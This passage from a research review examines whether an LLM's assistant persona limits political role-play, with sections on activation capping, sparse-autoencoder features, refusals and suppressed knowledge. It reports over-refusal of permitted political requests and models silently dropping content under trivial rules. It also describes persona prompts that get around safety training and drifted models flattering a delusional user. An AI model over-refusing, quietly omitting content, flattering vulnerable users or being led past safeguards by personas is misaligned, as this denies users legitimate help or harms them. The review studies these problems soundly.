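The team also pushed models in the opposite direction, towards the assistant, while using persona prompts designed to get around their safety training. Llama, in the role of an eco-extremist, suggested vandalism and cyberattacks against businesses. With the push, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. In the role of an author who advocates the subjugation of women, it proposed limiting women's role in politics without the push, and tackling bias and stereotypes with it. The push changed the eco-extremist's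 methods but not its cause, whereas it more or less reversed the author's position. These are selected examples of extreme personas, so they can't show whether an ordinary conservative persona would also drift towards the assistant's opinions.

Finally, the team tested a way of stopping models from straying too far. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation h at a layer only if it falls below a floor τ on the axis:

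h ← h − v · min( ⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0 )

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along the axis. Suppose v has length 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same.

The best-performing floor was the 25th percentile of the positions in the answers used to map the roles. About three quarters of those answers, most of which came from role prompts, already lay above it, so the cap should leave much role-play alone. Lu and colleagues applied the cap to eight layers of Qwen and sixteen of Llama. Harmful replies to 1,100 persona prompts of this kind fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one conversation, Qwen still played a broker of insider information, but it refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

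None of those four tests measures how faithfully a model plays a role, so the cap may make role-play worse without the tests detecting it. The right floor also depends on the language. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) reports that thresholds set in English do not transfer to other languages in Qwen3-32B.

Without a cap, the model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message. Requests for practical explanations tended to bring it back to the assistant. In the insider-trading conversation, an uncapped Qwen gave unethical advice at first, then returned to its usual range after several such requests. It refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns. A political questionnaire also consists of short, well-defined tasks, so a long one might likewise draw a model out of a persona and back to the assistant, though Lu and colleagues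 did not test this.

### Assistant features in a janitor, a teacher, a robot and a dog

A position on one axis can't show which parts of the assistant remain when the model plays a role. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined those parts with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions, called features, often correspond to something recognisable, and researchers can test what a feature does by strengthening or weakening it while the model writes.

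One study tested Gemma-3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, in three conditions. The model replied to emotional messages as itself, replied to them as one of four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote stories whose characters expressed emotions. The study found six features that gave other speakers the assistant's habits, such as offering help or comforting the user.

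On average, these features were active in 81.8% of the assistant's replies and 56.6% of the personas' replies, but they varied widely (±17.4 and ±27.9 percentage points). One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of replies from every speaker, including the dog. In the stories, none of the six was active more than 2.2% of the time.

Danilov and colleagues also identified two features linked to what they call immersive simulation, in which the model writes from inside a character. One appeared in 4.3% of the assistant's replies, 45% of the teacher persona's, and nearly all of the other three personas' replies. Suppressing this feature made the text sound more like an assistant attempting a portrayal. They conclude that when the model plays a role, it keeps a core of assistant features and adds content specific to the role, and they report the same pattern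 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The emotional messages weaken this conclusion. Almost anyone would comfort a distressed person, so the comforting feature may be a response to the user's distress and unrelated to the assistant. The stories are a poor control because their characters had no user to comfort. A better control would be to have a base model write the same personas' replies. If the features were just as active there, post-training could not be their source.

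Personas can also share features with the assistant without sharing its values. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) identified a direction that tracks which tasks the default assistant prefers, and used it to steer a model under six persona prompts. On average, the personas chose a task about 5% of the time when steered strongly against it and about 95% when steered strongly towards it. Yet on open-ended prompts, steering with the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil. The personas apparently used the same mechanism for choosing as the assistant but kept their own preferences. A conservative persona might likewise share much of the assistant's internal state and still express conservative views.

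### Similar activations, different text

Even when a model's internal representations closely match a persona, it may not produce the expected text. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* by changing a model's K/V cache. The cache stores the "keys" and "values" that each layer has computed for earlier tokens, which the model uses to write the next one.

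In one experiment, researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to write as a terse, experienced nurse, but replaced the nurse persona's cache with one from the persona of an anxious coding bootcamp graduate. They measured internal alignment by comparing the altered cache's values with those of both personas, with higher scores meaning a closer match to the graduate. In layers 9 to 20, the score was 0.94 when they replaced the cache in every layer and 0.89 when they replaced it only in those layers.

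Despite the similar alignment, replacing every layer gave 24.8 phrases typical of the graduate per 100 words and made the text repetitive ("three months, three months, three months"), while replacing only the middle layers gave 15.5 and left the vocabulary more varied. Replacing layers 1 to 8 produced a match of 0.91 within those layers but almost none of the graduate's phrases.

Some of the high alignment is automatic, because the replaced layers contain the graduate's own values. Measuring near the end of the network avoids this problem. There, the model moved about equally far towards the graduate whether the team replaced all the layers, the middle ones or the late ones, but replacing the late layers produced by far the most repetitive text.

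This is a very small study, with one model, one pair of personas, one question about a sourdough starter and ten short answers per setting. The graduate's typical phrases include "um" and "oh no", so garbled text can score as a good imitation. Sun and colleagues therefore don't claim to have controlled the persona. The study is still a useful warning against assuming that a persona that looks half like the assistant internally will also answer half like it.

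The available behavioural evidence is about villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that models portray characters less faithfully the less moral the characters are, often replacing subtle manipulation with crude aggression. Models with strong safety training did particularly badly. A persisting assistant character would be expected to produce these results, but training against deceitful text could also produce them on its own. Such training is less likely to interfere when a model supports a tax cut, because doing so isn't deceitful.

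### A steady default by design

Developers want some of this persistence. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, treats objectivity as a default and distinguishes it from style. A user can change the style implicitly. For example, under the *Model Spec* (2025), asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate permits swearing. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that objectivity and truthfulness change only on explicit instruction, so that the user can see when the model has taken a side.

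OpenAI published the current version on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), this version drops most of the detailed guidance on style, because style should depend on the user's preferences, language and culture, but keeps objectivity as a firmer rule. Users and developers can still explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer one from what the user seems to want to hear.

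The model should write a one-sided newspaper column if asked, because the request is explicit. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec told models to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum but not to help with targeted manipulation of political views. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice.

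Anthropic's aims for Claude are much the same: no unsolicited political opinions, but a fair account of opposing views on request.

"Answer as a conservative" is an explicit instruction too. If a model's answers hardly change when it is given this instruction, the model is falling short of OpenAI's policy rather than showing intended restraint. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not fully reflect its updated guidelines, so such a failure is quite possible. Training for neutrality could also affect how models respond to requests for a viewpoint. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a press article, argues that OpenAI's changes make ChatGPT less likely to role-play someone with strong political opinions.

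A test of even-handedness could easily miss such a problem. One way to test for it is to ask the model for the same kind of text on both sides, for example a column for a tax cut and a column against it, and compare their quality. Two equally weak columns would pass this test. Supporters of each side would have to judge their own side's column separately to find out whether the model can represent that side.

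### Should a model adopt its user's values?

People who want models to adapt more readily can point out that the default isn't neutral. Most of the models the Zagreb team tested were left-leaning and progressive by default. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that models' English answers leaned towards secular and individualist values. A user who shares these values gets answers that reflect them without asking, while a religious traditionalist has to write an instruction first, and may not know they can.

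OpenAI makes a similar argument from autonomy. It says that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging morality at a very broad level. In February 2025, it also endorsed the principle that AI should let people explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

The case for a steady default is strongest where the model would have to guess. A model that infers conservatism from a user's hometown or writing style may be wrong, and the user may never notice that the answers are slanted. Guessing what users want to hear can also turn into flattery. Lu and colleagues describe models that drifted from the assistant character in long emotional conversations. Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and Llama encouraged another user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping,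 Qwen hedged and Llama recognised the signs of distress. Lu and colleagues recommend training that anchors models more firmly to their intended character.

An explicit request avoids most of these dangers, since the user knows what they asked for. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether a model should argue as a traditionalist unasked, and less about whether it should be able to. A slanted default is a good reason to correct that default, but it does little to justify letting the model guess each user's politics.

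Stronger anchoring could still make explicit requests harder to fulfil. If harmlessness and political moderation lie along the same direction in a model, training that protects vulnerable users may also weaken a requested partisan voice. If the two are separable, developers can protect those users without weakening that voice. The insider-trading example is encouraging because the capped model kept its role while declining to do harm, but it is only one conversation and isn't about politics.

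### How to test whether the assistant limits the shift

To show that the assistant character limits the shifts, a researcher would have to weaken it while leaving the political prompt unchanged. In the invented example from the start, the model's answers were still 0.38 away from those of real conservatives after the instruction "answer as a conservative". If the assistant character is responsible, steering the model slightly away from it along the Assistant Axis should reduce that distance, perhaps to 0.20, and steering towards it should increase the distance.

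The experiment would need several controls. Pushes of the same size in random directions should have no such effect. The push should also bring a left-wing persona closer to real left-wingers, because if it moved every persona to the right, the axis would overlap with a political direction like those that Kim and colleagues found. The researcher would also have to compare the result with answers made equally varied by other means, since extra variety alone can bring answers closer to survey results. The push would have to stay small, because Qwen's economist quickly became a mystic.

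None of the studies above changed the assistant's influence and measured the effect on political shifts. Lu and colleagues changed its influence but measured identity and harmful replies, while Danilov and colleagues studied personas with no political views. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured political groups but did not intervene on the assistant. The idea that the assistant limits political shifts is therefore plausible but untested.

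Llama 3.3 70B would suit the experiment because Lu and colleagues have already found its Assistant Axis and released their code. The prompting results for this model also conflict, since two-word labels shifted its answers a long way and nine answered examples hardly shifted them in English. If the answered examples left the model much closer to the assistant end of the axis than the labels did, and steering it slightly away from that end then produced the missing shift, the persistence of the assistant character could explain part of the conflict.

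## Is an unexpressed view suppressed or absent?

When a user asks for a conservative answer and the model still answers unlike real conservatives, it may have learned the view without expressing it, or it may never have learned the view well. A view is suppressed if the model can state it well after a change that adds no information about the view. It is absent if the model can state it well only after being given or taught its content. The difference matters to developers because changing the post-training could bring out a suppressed view, while an absent one requires more text by people who hold it.

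### How much information does a test supply?

Shuffling the answer options gives a model no information about what conservatives think. The label "conservative" specifies which view to express but not what the view contains, so good answers after the label alone show that the model had already learned the view. After a 200-word persona that states many of the positions outright, like some of the Zagreb team's, good answers show instead that the model can follow instructions.

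Information theory offers a rough way to measure this. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. A label that picks out one of eight ideologies supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Suppose a model is given the label and its answers to 20 yes/no questions match those of most supporters of that ideology on 18. Random guessing would match at least that many only about once in 5,000 attempts. The label only selects one of eight sets of answers, so the sets must come from the model. If the prompt had stated 16 of the 20 positions, a model that copied those and guessed the other four would have a 69% chance of matching at least 18, so the same score would be almost no evidence of stored knowledge.

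A detailed intervention is still informative if researchers score only the questions it doesn't cover. *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) did this with training instead of a prompt. It fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on partisan answers about one topic, then measured the model's slant on others. After training on right-wing answers about guns, 55% of the model's answers about the economy leaned right, compared with 0.7% after training on left-wing answers about guns. The training examples were about guns, so the economic positions must have come largely from what the model had learned before. The effect was weaker for immigration (39% against 9%) and gender (18% against 1%). The model may have learned less about right-wing views on gender, or its pretraining text may have linked them less closely to views on guns. Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and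 the result shows only that it could take right-wing positions, not that it could argue for them well.

Activation steering is harder to place on this scale. Gurgurov and colleagues gave seven open models the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the prompt in each. They then steered the models in English, Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. The steering direction was the difference between the average attention-head activations for examples from two opposing classes. Steering pushes a model toward one class without adding arguments to the prompt. It reliably shifted the answers in several languages, so the models could give answers other than their defaults. But the test only measures how far a model agrees with a statement, and a model needs little knowledge of a position to switch from "agree" to "disagree". The free-text statements that Kim and colleagues obtained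 by steering are better evidence that a model has learned a view's content.

The unsteered answers also varied across the 14 languages. In Turkish, Aya-Expanse-8B's answers fell in the right-wing authoritarian quarter of the compass, while nearly all the models leaned towards the libertarian left in English. Switching languages hints at who the user might be, but it adds no political arguments. These models therefore contain positions that don't appear in their default English answers. Some of the variation may come from a weak grasp of the language, since several models failed to give a usable answer more often in languages such as Persian and Russian.

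### Missing by default, available on request

A simple test of suppression is to compare what a model writes by default with what it can produce on request. *Learned but Not Expressed* (Shigemura, 2026) applied this test to GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models wrote 300 texts, half stories and half practical advice, about situations such as a conflict between people or a shortage of resources. In none of the texts did a problem go away without a causal explanation, for example through divine intervention or unexplained coincidence. When the prompt asked for examples of such solutions, the three models supplied them in 25, 26 and 24 of 30 trials each. Shigemura concludes that the models had learned these solutions but suppressed them in ordinary writing.

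The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody measured how often people would write such endings. If 1% of human stories ended this way, a sample of 150 would have no such endings about 22% of the time. People probably almost never write such endings in practical advice. Shigemura was also the only annotator, and counted ambiguous cases as ordinary solutions.

One of the prompts also supplied two of the answers, because it asked for non-causal explanations "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence". A political version of the study would have the same weaknesses. If a model never volunteered a conservative opinion in 300 answers about tax, we would need to know how often people volunteer one when answering the same questions. If we then asked it for "conservative opinions, such as support for lower taxes" and it supported lower taxes, we would learn only that it can repeat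 its prompt.

### Views that a model knows in outline

Many views probably lie between suppressed and absent. A model may have learned that conservatives generally want lower taxes without having learned how a religious traditionalist and a free-market conservative would disagree about child benefits. A prompt with only the label "conservative" would then produce the right position with generic reasons, and a longer description would improve the answer.

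An unfamiliar case can reveal this kind of coarse knowledge. Asghari and Bialy, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI Testing Large Language Models’ Comprehension of Political Ideologies*, asked seven models to apply two theories of justice to a society of sentient geometric shapes. John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off, while Robert Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired fairly. The test's three levels were recalling the theories, applying them and reflecting on them. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic responses. A model can't pass such a test by repeating a textbook summary, because it has to apply the theories to a case that textbooks don't cover. But ordinary voters don't set out their views as systematically as Rawls and Nozick did, so a model could pass this test and still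 know little about how conservatives reason.

A model can also contain better information about a region than about the individual countries in it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The models gave identical answers for all 14 Arabic-speaking countries on 66.5% of the questions when prompted in Arabic and 46.5% when prompted in English, although real survey answers differ considerably between these countries. Switching from English to Arabic doesn't remove any information about Iraq or Sudan from a model, so missing knowledge can't explain the 20-point increase, though it could explain some of the 46.5%.

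Longer persona descriptions give mixed evidence about whether models know some views only coarsely. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, only the larger models responded to the extra detail. They may have lacked some of the information, or the longer text may have made the request clearer. The researchers suggest that the small models couldn't integrate a nuanced description into their answers. If so, a model can fail to express a view even when the prompt contains all of it, for a reason other than suppression or missing information. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models struggled with the authoritarian left because it is rare in the training text or because post-training had changed how they represent it.

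### What lies behind a refusal?

Zahraei and colleagues studied whether models refuse to answer because they lack knowledge. They took 864 questions, with 1.53 million human responses, from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index. They classed 29 questions as sensitive, on subjects such as gender equality, religious tolerance and acceptance of LGBTQ+ people. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the harmless ones.

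A model that is about to refuse still assigns some probability to each answer on the survey's scale. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 4, and the model gives these four answers probabilities of 0.3%, 0.3%, 0.6% and 1.8%, with the other 97% going to the opening words of a refusal. Scaled up so that they add to 100%, the four become 10%, 10%, 20% and 60%, with an average answer of 3.3. The score for accuracy is

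score = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / (highest answer − lowest answer)

If the survey average is 3.0, the score is 1 − 0.3/3 = 0.9. To check the method, Zahraei and colleagues applied it to questions that the models did answer. The most probable option matched the written answer 92.5% of the time.

When models refused to answer sensitive questions, their internal probabilities scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.690 for the answers they gave. This pattern held in 19 of the 23 models that had been through safety training or similar tuning. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that post-training usually blocks this knowledge without erasing it. The difference in scores is statistically clear but small, about 0.08 of a point on a four-point scale.

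The gap may also arise simply because the models refused different questions from the ones they answered. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.75 on one topic and 0.65 on another, whether it refuses or answers. If two thirds of its refusals concern the first topic and two thirds of its answers concern the second, refusals will average 0.717 and answers 0.683. This gap is larger than the one in the study, yet it involves no suppressed knowledge. The study's results suggest something similar happened. Questions about LGBTQ+ acceptance had the highest refusal rate (42%) and fairly accurate answers, while the models readily answered questions about gender equality but often got them wrong.

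Zahraei and colleagues argue that the gap is not a measurement error, because moderately sensitive questions showed none. This is a good reply to the worry that the method makes refusals look better in general, but a different mix of topics would also produce a gap on the sensitive questions alone. When they repeated the analysis on a wider set of 222 questions that other language models had rated as sensitive, the difference in average scores disappeared, although the internal distributions still looked better on the added questions in most of the instruction-tuned models. They interpret this as a sign that suppression affects only the topics that safety training targets, but a result that depended on a few unusual questions would produce a similar pattern.

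Their comparison of training stages avoids part of this problem. In the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3, refusals of sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after fine-tuning on examples to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of the answers it did give rose from 0.599 to 0.670 and then stayed about the same. Post-training evidently made the model refuse more often without making its other answers less accurate.

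The team also changed a model's activations to make it refuse more or less often. When the model stopped refusing, it gave the answer that its internal probabilities had already favoured. This is the study's strongest evidence for suppression, because the question stayed the same and the intervention added no information about opinion in any country. Another intervention, which transferred activations between countries, covered only 8 of the 29 sensitive questions in one model.

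Even among these 29 questions, Zahraei and colleagues classed only 11 as suppressed. The models often refused to answer these, but were accurate when they did answer. The researchers classed another 9, mostly on gender equality, as misrepresented and found no serious problem with the remaining 9. An accurate average answer also doesn't show that a model can represent people's reasons for their views.

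In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about refusals on American political questions. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Gemma-2-9B on 126 two-sided questions. Each model answered in its default role, as a liberal and as a conservative, each time with liberal arguments, conservative arguments or none in the prompt. Gemma could answer as either a liberal or a conservative. Llama often refused when the prompt asked it to answer as a conservative or presented conservative arguments, especially on socially disputed topics.

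Activation steering produced a similar contrast. It varied Gemma's probability of a liberal answer between nearly 100% and 45%, but Llama's only between 96% and 80%. Stronger steering towards conservatism made Gemma's answers more conservative, but mostly made Llama refuse more often.

To explain the difference, Kabir and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to count the political features in each model, and found 7.3 times as many in Gemma as in Llama. They also had another model identify the topics of political statements from descriptions of the active features alone. It did well with Gemma's features but failed almost completely with Llama's. They infer that Llama refuses because it lacks the political concepts needed to answer as a conservative.

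A later version of the paper tests this by removing Gemma's 71 most prominent political features. Gemma, which had hardly ever refused before, then refused much more often on most topics. Removing any 71 important features might have a similar effect, so the result needs to be compared with removing 71 unrelated ones. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may also have damaged Gemma's ability to follow instructions, which would explain some of the failures.

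The count of features is also open to doubt. The autoencoder for Llama was trained on the base model, but the experiment used the instruction-tuned version, so the autoencoder may have missed features that post-training had changed. When Kabir and colleagues simply counted the features that distinguished the two sides' answers, Gemma had only about twice as many as Llama. With just two models, any other difference between them could explain the refusals.

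Other evidence suggests that Llama-3.1-8B has learned more about conservatism than its refusals imply. Probes can separate conservative from liberal lawmakers in Llama-3.1's activations. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, the label "right-authoritarian" moved the 8B model's answers clearly to the right and towards authority. The label is only two words long, so the model must have drawn on what it had already learned to produce those answers. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) found that this model refused 63% of a set of politically sensitive prompts, and that the rate fell by nearly 50 percentage points when the researchers removed the political concept from its internal representation. This drop would be unexpected if the model refused because it had too few political concepts. The researchers suggest blunt guardrails or excessive sensitivity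 to political contexts as possible causes of the refusals.

Kabir and colleagues may still be right about how well Llama could argue. Llama may represent the fact that conservatives oppose a policy but have too few concepts to develop their reasons, and it may also tend to refuse. Kabir and colleagues asked questions with only two possible answers, which can't show whether this is so. A better test would compare conservative columns written by the two models on topics that neither refuses to write about.

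### Content that disappears without a refusal

A model can also leave out what it knows while appearing to cooperate. *One Token Away from Collapse* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight trivial rules, such as a ban on commas or on the word "the", on 40 prompts asking for explanations, advice and comparisons. A judge model compared each answer with one written without the rule, and rated the restricted answers 14% to 48% less comprehensive across seven instruction-tuned models.

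In a sample of 192 pairs, the restricted answers were shorter and kept only 49.8% of the factual claims in the originals. Ten human evaluators, who didn't know which answer was which, also found that the restricted answers lost more in information than in style. The base versions of three models showed no consistent loss under the same rules, which suggests that post-training is the cause.

Banning commas doesn't remove a model's knowledge of the subject, so the missing claims were suppressed in the sense defined above. To confirm that the models could give fuller answers under such restrictions, the researchers had them answer freely and then rewrite the answer without commas or without "the". The table shows the average length as a share of the unrestricted answer's length.

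| Model | Rule applied from the start | Free answer, then rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

The second pass added no content except the model's own first answer, so this recovery passes the information test. But the experiment covered only ten prompts and two rules, and it measured length, which a model can regain by padding. The rewrite instruction also told the model to stay comprehensive, which alone may have produced some of the gain.

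Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think the models plan too short an answer as soon as they read the rule. Before a model had written a word, a linear probe on its activations predicted 51% to 94% of the variation in answer length. In base models, such probes did worse than guessing the average.

More realistic rules, such as a corporate tone or cautious legal wording, also made answers 22% to 34% less comprehensive. None of the prompts involved political arguments, but the same effect could distort studies of them. If a persona prompt asks for a plain-spoken conservative farmer and the model writes a thin column, the plain speech may be responsible. A researcher could check this by asking for an equally plain-spoken farmer with no stated politics, or one on the left. The columns should also be judged side by side, because the judge found a loss of only 3.5% when it rated answers one at a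 time, compared with 23% when it compared the same model's answers directly.

A prompt that forbids a subject has to mention or describe it. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, studied such prompts with 17 concepts, from white bears to politics and religion. A typical prompt asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe an arctic environment without mentioning white bears. The model didn't mention them, but a probe could still find the concept in its activations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average output of the probes in the first layer was 0.16 when the prompt left the concept out, 0.79 when it forbade the concept and 0.76 when it asked for it.

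This is unsurprising, because the prompt contains the forbidden words and the probe read an average over all the prompt's tokens. At the last token alone, the difference was smaller (0.39 against 0.67 in the third layer) and faded in deeper layers. Across layers and models, probes usually detected a concept most clearly when it was requested, less clearly when it was forbidden, and least clearly when it was not mentioned.

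Prompts that described the animal without naming it gave similar results, but a description also supplies the concept. The study therefore can't show whether a model has stored a view that its prompt doesn't mention. It does show that a concept can be present in the activations and missing from the text. Texts written under the ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts from prompts without the concept, by about a quarter of the usual spread between texts. The evidence is correlational, and Ramnauth and Scassellati leave open whether the model uses the forbidden concept to obey the instruction.

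### The 2024 case against suppression

If post-training suppresses much useful content, base models should give good answers that the assistants trained from them leave out. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, looked for such answers and found few. They mainly compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 other open questions.

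On the controversial topics, the chat model's answers resembled one another more than the base model's did, but they were also much longer, averaging 412 words compared with 37. The base model usually said "yes" or "no", while the chat model more often presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, where repeated answers differ, to Overton pluralism, where a single answer covers a range of reasonable views. On the open questions, they found that most of what the base model said and the chat model left out came from unhelpful answers.

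GPT-4 judged the helpfulness, which weakens the conclusion. Because it is also instruction-tuned, it may rate balanced answers above forceful one-sided arguments. Arguments that post-training had made rarer could then count as low quality. Even if the judgements are right, a chat model that lists both sides has only shown that it can describe a view, which is not enough for a user who wants a persuasive column.

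Lake and colleagues then asked whether post-training had added anything. They gave Llama 2 and Mistral base models worked examples and hints about the content of the assistant's answer. With this help, the base models' answers were as similar to the assistant's as the assistant's answers were to each other. Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently bring out a capacity, the model already has it. This result may not fully meet the stricter information criterion, because the hints supplied some of the content and may account for part of the match. The experiment also tested only whether base models could match the assistant, not the reverse. It therefore supports the claim that post-training adds little to a base model, but provides little evidence about what post-training makes harder to elicit.

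These models were small and are now several generations old. The 2026 measurements of Olmo 3 are the closest later check on the idea that the lost variety was mostly poor-quality output, and they support it only for some tasks. The idea also doesn't fit the comma experiment, in which instruction-tuned models dropped half of their own factual claims.

### Which result supports which conclusion?

The table sorts the studies by how much information each intervention gave the model about the view or content in question, starting with the least. The brief training that taught a small model to sample belongs near the top, since its improvement carried over to book preferences, which the training had not covered.

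| Result | Information supplied | Conclusion it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal probabilities at refusal (Zahraei and colleagues) | None about the survey answers | Suppression on some sensitive questions, misrepresentation on others | Models refused and answered different questions |
| Recovery by a second pass (Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues) | None beyond the model's own first answer | Suppression of content by a trivial rule | Measured length, on ten non-political prompts |
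| Fewer refusals without the political concept (*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*) | None | Blunt guardrails in Llama-3.1-8B | Doesn't test how well the model could argue |
| Steering in five languages (Gurgurov and colleagues) | A direction | More positions available than the default | Needs only agreement or disagreement |
| Refusals as a conservative (Kabir and colleagues) | An instruction, sometimes with arguments | Missing capability in Llama-3.1-8B | Two models, and other evidence that Llama knows the view |
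| Theories applied to a new case (Asghari and Bialy) | The case, but not its solution | Coarse knowledge in several models | Two well-documented philosophers |
| Training on one topic (*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*) | Positions on a different topic | Stored links between political positions | An old model, scored only for slant |
| Longer personas (*Navigating the digital spectrum*) | Many of the view's principles | Coarse knowledge in larger models, or unclear labels | Can't separate thin training data from post-training |
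| Base models imitating assistants (Lake and colleagues) | Worked examples and hints about content | Little added by post-training | Doesn't test what post-training suppresses |
| Forbidden concepts (Ramnauth and Scassellati) | The concept itself | A concept can be active but unmentioned | Can't show stored knowledge |
| Solutions listed on request (Shigemura) | Examples of the answer | Neither suppression nor absence | One annotator and no human base rate |
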